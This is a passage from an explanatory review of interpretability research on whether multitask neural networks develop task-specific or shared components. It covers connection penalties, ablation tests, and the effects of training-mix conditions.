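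The researchers used the network's gradients to estimate how much removing a single weight would change each of the five results. From these estimates they computed a specialisation score, which rises when each weight matters for fewer tasks. At the end of training, the median score in the third hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak penalty and 0.883 with one five times as strong. The first layer stayed much less specialised. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed the weights one at a time instead of estimating the effect. They found that a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks large weights but rarely removes small ones, produced less specialisation in the deeper layers.

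The study's other main test is less convincing. For each task, the researchers kept the most important quarter of the weights in each matrix, except any whose effect was below a minimum, and removed the rest. The network could still largely do that task but got worse at the others. However, the researchers also removed output weights, and an output weight for $ab$ can't affect the result for $a+b$. Keeping only the weights that matter for $a+b$ therefore disconnects the other four outputs, even if all five tasks share every hidden neuron. The specialisation scores for the hidden layers don't have this problem.

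The researchers also computed $a(a+b)$ by feeding the addition subnetwork's result into the multiplication subnetwork. This worked without retraining, but it also worked for networks trained without a penalty. It shows that the subnetworks can still add and multiply, but any network that can do both could compute $a(a+b)$ by running twice.

The network computes all five results for every input, so a probe has no task identity to decode. Task-specific parts can therefore exist without a task identity. The separate outputs probably make these parts easier to form than in a language model, where all tasks share one output.

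### Parts that serve several tasks

Tasks can also share only some parts. Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, trained two-layer transformers to copy, reverse, group or sort lists of coloured shapes, with a token indicating which of six tasks to perform. Their best network had only five attention heads, one in the first layer and four in the second.

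Switching off a single head usually hurt performance on several tasks. One head in the second layer consistently attended to the first item of the next group in all four grouping and sorting tasks, whether the groups were shapes or colours. After the first layer, activations for the same items clustered by shape when the task was to group by shape, and by colour when it was to group by colour. A probe could probably read the task from these activations, even though the network uses many of the same heads for different tasks.

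Neuroscientists have studied the same question in recurrent networks, which process input step by step, carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Yang et al. (2019) trained such networks on about 20 tasks in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) continued this work in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. According to Li and McClelland, both studies found that related tasks reuse parts of the computation, although individual neurons were often highly selective for certain tasks.

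These two findings are compatible if the parts correspond to operations. For example, a group of neurons that holds a value in memory would be active in every task with a delay and inactive in the others. Its neurons would look selective, but removing them would damage all the delay tasks. Tests that switch off neurons in language models could miss such a group if they measured only damage to a single task or domain.

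### Training conditions that produce separate parts

In these experiments, training on several tasks wasn't enough to give each task its own part. Networks developed more task-specific parts under two conditions.

The first was unequal exposure. When one copying rule dominated early training, the networks learned the two rules one after the other and used partly different pathways. Han and colleagues' regression networks fit this pattern, since the task they learned first also formed its own cluster first. The second was a penalty on connections, which favoured separate parts even when the network learned all its tasks together, but mainly in the deeper layers and when each task had its own output.

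Whether the network was trained on few or many Markov chains, it handled all of them with one shared mechanism rather than a separate part for each. The mechanism used a task signal only when there were few chains.

The evidence is strongest for unequal exposure, because Bruijns and colleagues changed only the training mix and then tested the components directly. Chen and colleagues' method of adding recurrence rules one at a time would be a further test. If learning tasks in sequence generally separates them, networks trained this way should have more specialised components than networks trained on all the rules at once, but Chen and colleagues compared only the two groups' accuracy.

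How this applies to language models is unclear. They learn many tasks at once, as in the balanced curriculum, but some tasks are far more common than others, so the constant 85:15 mix may be the closer comparison. Refusals spread little in networks trained on that mix too.
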